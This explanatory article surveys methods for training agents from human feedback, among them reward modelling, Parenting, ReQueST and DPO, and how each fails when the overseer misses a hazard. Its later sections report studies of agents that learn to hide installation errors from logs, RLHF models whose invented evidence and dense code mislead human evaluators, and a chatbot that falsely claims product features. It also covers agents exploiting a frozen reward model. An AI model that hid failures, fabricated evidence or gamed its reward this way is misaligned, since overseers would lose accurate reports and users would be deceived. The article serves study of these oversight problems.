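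2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

The third process needs a formula that turns scores into a prediction of the person's choice. The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

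P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its prediction depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, so it is 73% whether the clips score 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training reduces the same cross-entropy loss that Parenting applies to its policy, with P(1 ≻ 2) as the prediction. Suppose clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If they prefer clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

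People sometimes click on the wrong clip, and the formula gives this error a large loss when the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. With a score difference of 10, this assumption reduces the loss from a wrong click from 10 to about 3.

That allowance suits an overseer who makes occasional mistakes, but not one who makes the same mistake every time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the same formula and acknowledges that leaving out a person's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences about their preferences. If viewers never object to a hazard because they don't know it is one, nothing in their answers will train a reward model to penalise it.

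### An hour of clips for a backflip

Reward models are mainly meant to save human time. A reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anybody can rate. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

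On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one that learned from the actual score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, it never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which a reward function would have been hard to write by hand. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

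In reward modelling, a two-second clip is enough because reinforcement learning adds up the predicted rewards over a much longer stretch of behaviour. Parenting trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it needs maturation to look equally far ahead.

People have to keep making comparisons while the agent learns, however. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a starker result from a later Atari experiment. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted score kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

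The Blocker in Road Runner failed for much the same reason. An agent that optimises against a fixed copy of human judgement tends to find the places where the copy is wrong. Fresh comparisons let people correct these errors if they are visible in the clips.

### Why keep the reward separate?

Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general research direction for getting agents to do what their users intend. They assume that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. Giving demonstrations or judging how good each action is demands more of a person, who has to know roughly what the best behaviour would be. With a reward model, the agent works out which of its earlier actions led to the good result.

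Developers can also check a separate reward model by testing its predictions on human judgements left out of the training data, and they can reuse it with a more capable agent. When researchers compared the learned reward with the real score in nine Atari games, the two agreed well in some games, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. A directly trained policy combines the agent's goal with its skill at reaching that goal, so when it fails, developers have a harder time telling which went wrong.

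Leike and colleagues also write that training a policy directly on feedback would require feedback on every interaction. This is too strong, because Parenting, which appeared soon afterwards, needs feedback on only a small subset of the agent's actions.

Reward modelling is now best known as a way to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns to give each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the chatbot can exploit flaws in the reward model. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths problem whose answer is known, they often use that check instead of the reward model's score.

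### A constant that reverses the choice

The two clips in a comparison normally have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference between their total rewards. For example, subtracting 1 per step lowers the totals for two 50-step clips by 50 each. The comparisons therefore can't determine the right constant, although the agent's behaviour may depend on it.

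Frye and Feige illustrate this with the map where the agent can irreversibly push a box into a corner. One reward model, ρ, gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 for everything else. Another, σ, gives 1 less than ρ on every step. The total rewards imply that the harmful route takes five steps and the safe one seven.

| Route | Steps | Total under ρ | Total under σ = ρ − 1 |
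|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Keep the box out of the corner | 7 | +1 | 1 − 7 = −6 |

Both models fit the comparisons equally well. An agent that optimises ρ takes the safe route, while one that optimises σ takes the harmful route, against the wishes of the person who made the comparisons.

The constant has to be wrong by a fair amount for this to happen. If the model adds a to every step, the safe route wins as long as

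1 + 7a > 0 + 5a, or a > −½

Subtracting 0.4 per step would do no harm. If the penalty for the irreversible push were 10 points instead of 1, the limit would be −5, so a strong penalty leaves more room for error. But if the constant were too high, such as an extra point for every step, and reaching the goal ended the attempt, the agent would do best to delay reaching it as long as possible.

The reversal occurs only when the routes differ in length. Suppose an agent that arrives early has to stand at the goal until the seventh step. Under σ, it loses another 2 points over the two idle steps, so the harmful route scores −7 and the safe one, at −6, correctly ranks higher again.

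Christiano and colleagues had already designed their experiments in roughly this way, but for a different reason. They removed every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as stopping an attempt when the robot fell over, because such endings reveal information about the task. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero, since comparisons do not determine the rewards' overall level. When all attempts last equally long, this shift does not change which policy is best.

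Shifting every score by a constant is also harmless for a chatbot if the reward model gives one score to the whole answer. Subtracting 1 turns scores of 3 and 1 into 2 and 0, so the better answer still leads by 2 points, however long either answer is.

For tasks where the length varies, developers can show people complete routes. The predicted probability that a person prefers the safe seven-step route is 73% under ρ and 27% under σ. If people consistently choose that route, training would reject σ.

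Frye and Feige accept that developers can solve the problem in practice by tuning the average reward. They object that developers would have to repeat the tuning for each new task, and that tuning is itself a kind of unsafe exploration because it means trying out wrong settings. That is a reasonable concern for a robot in somebody's home.

The objection also depends on Frye and Feige's assumption that people judge a clip only by the sum of its rewards. Their simulated parent also valued where a clip ended, and real people seem to do something similar. Knox and colleagues describe two clips that each earn −2, so a model that only adds up rewards predicts no preference between them. They expect people to prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible decisions. When they built this preference into the learning process, the learned reward functions produced policies that matched people's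 wishes better.

With this richer account of human judgement, the comparisons contain information about the constant. Pushing the box is the best decision under σ, so a reward model of that form would predict that people approve of the push. Their answers would contradict this prediction, even when the clips are of equal length.

### Falling off a cliff 900 times

The objection about unsafe exploration is more fundamental, because an agent with a perfect reward model still faces the dangers of trial and error. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent, using the true reward with a penalty for falling, to collect apples on a platform with open edges. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to.

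Direct policy learning doesn't solve this problem by itself either, since asking before acting nearly eliminated deaths on the island. Frye and Feige did not test an agent with a learned reward model there, but such an agent could also ask for guidance or use a Blocker. Leike and colleagues suggest learning constraints of this kind alongside the reward, because an agent may accept a large penalty if it can earn an even larger reward later. They see the main drawback as the burden on the human, who has to understand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome.

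Unsafe exploration is usually a minor problem for a chatbot in training. The chatbot may produce thousands of terrible answers, but they do little harm if nobody acts on them. Unsafe exploration is a much bigger problem for a robot, or for software that can send emails and delete files.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

An agent can also explore in its imagination. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which works as follows:

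1. The system collects recordings of behaviour in the real environment and learns to predict what each action will lead to.
2. It uses these predictions to compose clips of things that have not happened.
3. A person labels each step in these clips as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system trains its reward model on the labels.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the person is satisfied. Only then does the agent act in the real environment, choosing its actions by planning ahead with what it has learned.

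The system generates four kinds of clip. Some are clips on which several separately trained reward models disagree, so the person's label is likely to be informative. Others have the highest predicted reward and expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Clips with the lowest predicted reward provide examples of danger, and clips unlike any earlier ones add variety.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started near the goal, where it was unlikely to enter the trap, but in the final test it started on the far side. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe location, although the agent had visited none of them while learning the reward, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained with feedback only on real behaviour identified none of the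 unsafe locations, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues set this test up to favour their method. A program that knew where the trap was gave the labels, and the system could ask about any point on the map, even one it couldn't realistically reach. In an image-based car-racing game, the method worked best when the imagined clips stayed within what was possible under the learned model. Exploration in the first step can also lead the system into real danger. Reddy and colleagues argue that this risk is easier to accept because developers can reuse the environment model for many tasks, and that developers could train it on safe demonstrations instead.

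### 170 hours for two apples

The 2022 study by Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional world and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring this world while trying to avoid its dangers. These 160 person-hours produced 15,000 recordings, from which a neural network learned to predict the images that would follow each action. Contractors then spent another 10 person-hours giving feedback on simulated clips. They drew a curve under each clip instead of comparing clips, raising the curve as the agent approached an apple and dropping it to the lowest value when the agent came too close to the edge. The finished agent simulated 128 random courses of action, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried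 out its first half and then planned again.

In the version with open edges, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors caused all the remaining ones by mistake while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure without the recordings that contained falls, and the agent was about equally safe. It could avoid an edge that nobody in its data had fallen from, because the contractors had marked the area beside it as bad. This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, because it shows that a person who knows about a danger can teach an agent to avoid it without either of them causing an accident.

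The agent was worse at its task, though. The ordinary agent ate all three apples and a randomly moving agent ate one, while this agent ate two on average. Many of its failures came from blurry predictions in which apples appeared and disappeared. Video prediction has improved a lot since 2022, so this weakness may be easier to fix than the need for 160 hours of careful exploration.

ReQueST did better in a second version of the world, where the reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent took its rewards from the learned model instead and was the only one able to collect the apples.

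But the contractors knew from their instructions that the blocks were off limits. Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people can recognise the unsafe states in tasks of current interest. They admit that the assumption may not hold for future systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways that do harm precisely because no human can recognise them.

They also point out that some dangers have no warning zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is doing well until its gripper opens, so a person has nothing to mark like the area beside the cliff.

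The study gives some support to Frye and Feige's worry about tuning as well. Rahtz and colleagues chose their reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agents did in the "real" environment, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this where mistakes have real consequences. They also had to add a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

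Imagined clips can also leave out dangers that are missing from the recordings. If people have only ever cleaned floors with soap, a model trained on those recordings can't predict what happens when bleach meets ammonia, and its video would probably show an ordinary bucket of water. The person would have to notice the danger from the labels on the bottles, just as if they were watching the real robot. Leike and colleagues suggest describing hypothetical situations in words, since people also learn about bad outcomes from stories. This avoids the blurry video, but someone still has to think of the dangerous situation in order to describe it.

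### Training on preferences without a reward model

Since 2023, many developers have gone back to training policies directly on comparisons. The best-known method for language models is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the usual aim in training a chatbot, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting too far from the original model, π_ref. The best policy for that aim, π*, satisfies

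r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and c(x) is a number that depends only on the prompt. The higher an answer's reward, the more the best policy raises its probability relative to the original model.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels out. If d is the value of log(π/π_ref) for answer 1 minus its value for answer 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

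P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Developers can then train the policy on the comparisons by ordinary supervised learning, without a separate reward model. The term c(x) is the same kind of unknown constant that caused the problem with the box, but it causes no problem here because each answer has only one score.

DPO is closely related to Parenting, Frye and Feige's 2019 method. If β is 1 and the original model gives every option the same probability, DPO's formula becomes π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)), which is Parenting's prediction for two actions. In the corner of the island, where the policy rated "down" twice as likely as "right", Parenting's prediction for "right" started at one third. With that same policy as the original model, DPO's prediction starts at one half, because only changes from the original model affect it. To raise the prediction for "right" to 73%, training would have to multiply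 the odds of "right" against "down" by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 if β is 1, but about 22,000 if β is 0.1, so a low β allows the comparisons to move the policy very far.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* applies a similar idea to clips with many actions. It criticises the usual procedure for first fitting a reward to a mistaken account of human preferences and then spending a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version that measures each action against a reference policy, as DPO does for whole answers:

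A*(s, a) = α log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

A* is the advantage of an action under the best policy, and α plays the same role as β. A clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of these values over the clip, with later steps counting for less.

These methods can train on existing recordings, in which case the agent takes no actions during training. That addresses the objection about unsafe exploration better than ordinary reward modelling does, but only for training. Somebody or something still had to produce the recordings, and if they lack examples of danger, people can't express a preference about it. When the finished policy meets something unfamiliar, it acts, whereas a Parenting agent would stop and ask. Developers also lose some benefits of a separate reward model, such as being able to search for imagined behaviour that it scores high or low and show that behaviour to a person.

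Developers choosing among these methods mostly trade human time against the risk of accidents in training. Every method needs a person who can recognise harm, but the form in which that person sees the harm differs between methods.

| | Blocking (HIRL) | Parenting | Reward modelling | ReQueST | DPO and contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Each proposed action | Pairs of proposed actions and pairs of clips | Pairs of clips or answers | Imagined clips | Pairs of recorded clips or answers |
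| When | Before the action | Before the action if the surroundings are unfamiliar, otherwise afterwards | After the action, throughout training | Before the agent acts in the real environment | After the action, often before training starts |
| What the system learns | A Blocker, and a policy based on the task's own reward | A policy | A reward model, then a policy | A model of the environment and a reward model, used for planning | A policy |
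| Does the agent carry out unsafe actions in training? | Only those that the person or the Blocker misses | Rarely, if it asks often enough | Yes, unless it practises in a simulation | No, but people may cause accidents while exploring | Not if it trains on existing recordings, though these may contain some |
| Can the agent surpass the person? | Yes | Yes, through maturation | Yes, if judging is easier than doing | Yes in principle, though the 2022 agent did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes, if judging is easier than doing and the recordings are varied enough |
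| Human cost | About 4.4 hours for Pong, far more for agents that rarely err | About 50 answers for the island and 4,000 for the garden, all from a program | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task in 2017 | 170 hours in 2022 | Enough comparisons to cover the task |
| What the person must recognise | A dangerous action, in time to stop it | A dangerous action before it happens, and the better of two outcomes | Harm that is visible in a short clip or an answer | Danger in a scene that may be blurry or incomplete | Harm that is visible in a recording or an answer |

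## What does an agent learn when the overseer misses a hazard?

If the overseer misses a hazard, the agent learns that mistake the same way it would have learned the right answer. For example, on the map with the box, the harmful route through the corner takes five steps and the safe one takes seven.

Frye and Feige argue that Parenting avoids the harmful route because a parent would never reinforce a highly undesirable action. But suppose the overseer wants a fast agent and doesn't know that the box will get stuck. This overseer gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each step, the same values that Frye and Feige used to train their agents on mazes. The harmful route is worth 50 − 5 = 45 points and the safe one 50 − 7 = 43. An overseer who knew about the corner and deducted 10 points for a stuck box would value the harmful route at only 35.

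### One mistake in three systems

In HIRL, the overseer sees the agent propose the push and lets it through. The software records the push as acceptable and the Blocker trains on that record, so its danger score for the push might fall from 0.5 to 0.02. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the push would make the Blocker stop nearly every action. In Road Runner, the Blocker let through fatal actions that its overseers would have stopped. With the push, the Blocker copies its overseer correctly, so more labelling by the same overseer would only confirm the low score.

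In Parenting, the agent stops beside the box and asks the overseer to choose between two actions. Suppose it has sampled "down", which pushes the box towards the corner, and "left", which begins the longer route. The overseer adds the step's reward of −1 to the reward they expect afterwards, which gives −1 + 46 = 45 for "down" and −1 + 44 = 43 for "left", so they choose "down". If the policy gave each of the four actions a probability of 25%, the predicted probability of this choice was one half, and the loss is 0.69. Training might raise "down" to 55% and lower "left" to 15%, which reduces the loss to 0.24. If the overseer had understood the hazard and chosen "left", the same training would have raised the probability of "left" instead.

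Asking the overseer more often would produce the same answers. Maturation doesn't help either, because a longer clip ends with a box in a corner, and this overseer sees nothing wrong with that. The agent would still outperform the overseer, but when judged by the overseer's mistaken standard.

To train a reward model, developers could show the overseer both complete routes. The model would learn to deduct a point for every step and nothing for the push. It would then predict that the overseer prefers the harmful route with a probability of

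1 / (1 + exp(−(45 − 43))) ≈ 88%

An arbitrary constant in the reward can make an agent take the same route even if every answer was correct, but developers can fix that by tuning the constant. When the overseer misses a hazard, the reward model still describes the overseer accurately. Testing it on answers left out of its training data would therefore not reveal the problem, and neither would comparing separately trained copies, since they would agree with each other.

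The agent would also repeat the mistake on new maps, because what it learns through Parenting carries over to them. A household robot would presumably apply a wrong lesson about corners in a new home as readily as a correct one.

### Three ways to miss the corner

There are several reasons why an overseer might let the push through:

- **The hazard is hidden.** The camera does not show the corner.
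- **The hazard is visible but the overseer does not recognise it.** They see the box slide into the corner but don't know that the robot can only push, so it can never get the box out again.
- **The hazard becomes recognisable only later.** The overseer finds out next week, when they need the box.

A better camera would solve only the first problem. The other two require knowledge and time. Researchers have mostly studied the three problems separately, and their theory is much better for hidden hazards than for the other two.

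### Rewarding what the overseer believes happened

An overseer who sees only part of what an agent does has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from such guesses. In their model, the overseer sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o) about which course of events s produced it. The overseer then judges the observation by its expected return under that belief. But ordinary reward modelling treats the judgement as a reaction to what really happened. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns

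G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′)

where o is the observation that s produces, G is the true return, and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the overseer thinks possible. Training then favours whichever policy has the highest average G_obs, which means the policy that looks best to the overseer. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, so leaving out the reward model doesn't help.

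They illustrate this with an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, this subtracts a further r points, because the overseer would have wanted to know about the failure.

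The overseer reads only the log. If the agent suppresses the error message from a failed installation, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Let p_H be the probability that the overseer assigns to a hidden failure when they see such a log. They then value it at

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding it therefore looks better whenever

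p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An overseer who thinks it as likely as not that the agent is hiding something would still reward the agent for hiding it. If half of all installations succeed, the three policies compare as follows for this overseer:

| Policy | If CUDA installs | If it fails | True average | Average as the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
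| Install and suppress errors | 11 | −5, but looks like −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | – | – | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The agent learns to suppress errors because doing so gets a higher score. It doesn't have to know that there is an overseer, let alone intend to fool them.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the overseer and the overseer overestimates its return by more on average. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

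They call the other way to go wrong overjustification, which means lowering the true return to make the overseer underestimate it less. Their everyday example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. For a software agent, suppose that a successful installation normally produces no log entry, and that the agent can switch on a long report that the overseer would rather not read. Say success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, the report loses 1 if the installation succeeds, and half of all installations succeed. Installing quietly is then worth 2 points on average, and installing with the report 1.5. But if the overseer believes there is a 10% chance that silence means success, quiet installation looks worth −0.25, so the agent learns to produce the report. If the overseer instead believes there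 is a 90% chance, doing nothing, which also leaves no log entry, looks worth 4.5 points, so the agent learns to skip the installation.

Lang and colleagues prove that training can go wrong here only in these two ways, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. This follows because a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's or its average underestimate must be smaller.

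Some of the model's assumptions make oversight look easier than it is. It assumes that the overseer calculates expected values, which people rarely do. It also assumes that the agent doesn't report on its own work, but many of today's agents write the summary that their user reads.

### Correcting for the overseer's beliefs

If developers knew what an overseer believed, they could treat each judgement as applying to the behaviour the overseer believed had occurred, rather than to the agent's actual behaviour. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation tasks, with a simulated overseer whose exact beliefs were available to the learning system. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs produced the right policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

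In the fourth version, the agent kept suppressing errors because the overseer's judgements did not contain enough information to prevent it. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the overseer's judgement depends only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the overseer considers each. Suppose the overseer considers them equally likely. Both true values are 11, but values of 111 for success with suppressed errors and −89 for success without suppressing them would have the same average and explain every comparison equally well. An agent that optimised for those values would always suppress errors.

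In general, the comparisons cannot distinguish G from G + G′ if G′ averages to zero under the overseer's beliefs for every possible observation and can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The task with the long report has no ambiguity, so the overseer's judgements determine the true returns up to a constant. In such cases, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

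Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible state of a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. It mentions a 2017 case in which an overseer gave positive feedback to a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball. If the overseer believed the hand was holding the ball, a system that accounted for this belief could interpret the feedback as approval of holding balls. The work is theoretical so far.

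This could help with the box if developers knew that the overseer believed the robot could get it out again. They could then treat the overseer's answer as approval of a fast route that leaves the box movable. But the developers would also have to know that the belief is false, so somebody still has to know about the hazard.

### Wrong answers in plain view

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on overseers who have the facts in front of them. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model, makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

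In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, which averaged around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Correct decisions earned more money.

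The participants judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which came from before training and which from after. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of answers and arguments like these. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

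| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by participants | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that participants approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, participants choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because they used the full three minutes per question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

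The participants' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Invented economic statistics completely persuaded one participant. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The version from before training had passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test a student tried.

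Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### How well has the experiment held up?

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard one in which misleading behaviour emerged without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the model could only guess. When they ran the original setup themselves, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward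 an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the language model complete passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had not improved in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as had happened in the original setup.

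This is serious counter-evidence. It shows that the result for question answering depends heavily on details that the original study did not report, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. But they repeated only one of the three setups, and did not repeat the part with human participants. For the programming task they found milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. But they question how often it happens with paid annotators and a properly built system.

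Wen and colleagues told the researchers who repeated their experiment that they had limited the information deliberately, because real overseers don't have time to read long sources either. That limit is reasonable to study, but it changes what the experiment is about. A reward model that can't see the passage, like an overseer who sees only the log, rewards whatever looks good without the missing facts. The repeated experiment suggests that providing those facts can remove much of the incentive to mislead, at least when the judge can use them.

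The results on people are informative whichever side is right about the training. Participants had the passage, the question and a financial reason to be careful, yet they approved about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with a good argument. However, they had only three minutes for a long passage, and Wen and colleagues did not test people with more time or expertise. Both language models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each.

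### Judging before and after the consequences

Overseers can't see some harms when they have to judge, however carefully they look. A customer who asks a shopping chatbot for an 8K television may be delighted with its recommendation until the television arrives and turns out not to be 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on foresight feedback, given before the consequences are known, with training on hindsight feedback, given afterwards.

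An overseer who judges in advance has to predict how things will turn out, and the agent's words influence that prediction. A chatbot that exaggerates the advantages of a product raises the customer's expectations and therefore its rating. If the customer rates it after the purchase instead, the rating is based on what they got, and exaggeration no longer raises it.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and sometimes it would be unethical to let people suffer them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

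1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. The overseer sees this outcome and then gives feedback.
4. Developers train the chatbot on that feedback in the usual way, with or without a reward model.

Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, because the chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by making the product sound better.

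In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0. Another language model played the customers whose feedback trained the chatbot. With immediate feedback, satisfaction kept rising during training while true utility fell below zero, whereas both rose with hindsight. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

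Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and this choice was the measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
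| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the two chatbots equally well, so anyone who had collected only the first rating would have concluded that they were equally good. The later difference is large and the participants were real people, so this is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal. However, the evidence covers only imaginary purchases in ten scenarios, and the participants read prepared answers instead of conversing freely.

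The method also helps only if the simulation includes the harm. A language model can predict that a television without 8K resolution will disappoint someone who needs it. In the box example, it would have to predict that someone will want the box next week and that the robot won't be able to get it out. If it fails to predict this, the overseer will see a tidy room and approve. ReQueST's imagined clips have the same limitation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture processes with many stages and complicated causes.

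Real hindsight doesn't depend on a simulator, but it comes only after the damage is done. That is acceptable for a disappointing television, which the customer can return. But the box is already stuck by the time the overseer understands the problem, although their feedback can still keep the next box from getting stuck.

### Seeing danger where there is none

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose they believe that a box, once moved, can never be moved back, even in the middle of a room. On maps where the agent can reach the goal only by moving the box, this overseer would forbid every route, and the agent would never earn the 50 points for getting there.

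Guidance queries also become more tedious. Suppose that two of the four possible actions are fatal and the agent is equally likely to draw any pair. One time in six, it draws both fatal actions and the overseer has to answer "neither". If the overseer wrongly fears a third action, they will reject half of all pairs, and the only action they still accept may lead back to where the agent came from.

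False alarms can also last longer than missed hazards. If the overseer misses a hazard and a box gets stuck, somebody may eventually notice. But if the overseer never lets the agent move a box, nobody sees that moving it would have been harmless. The language models in Gallego's experiment coped fairly well with random false alarms because the same harmless step did not always set one off, whereas an overseer with a firm misconception raises the same false alarm every time.

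Making the overseer more suspicious in general isn't a good remedy for hidden hazards either. If only one in ten of the CUDA installations in the earlier example succeeds, the best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, because trying and logging any errors is worth −2.5 on average. But an overseer who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which loses 3.5 points per job compared with stopping. If the overseer is less than 83% sure, the agent learns to hide its failures instead. So ordinary training fails to find the best policy whether the overseer is trusting or suspicious. The overseer needs to see whether the agent attempted the installation.

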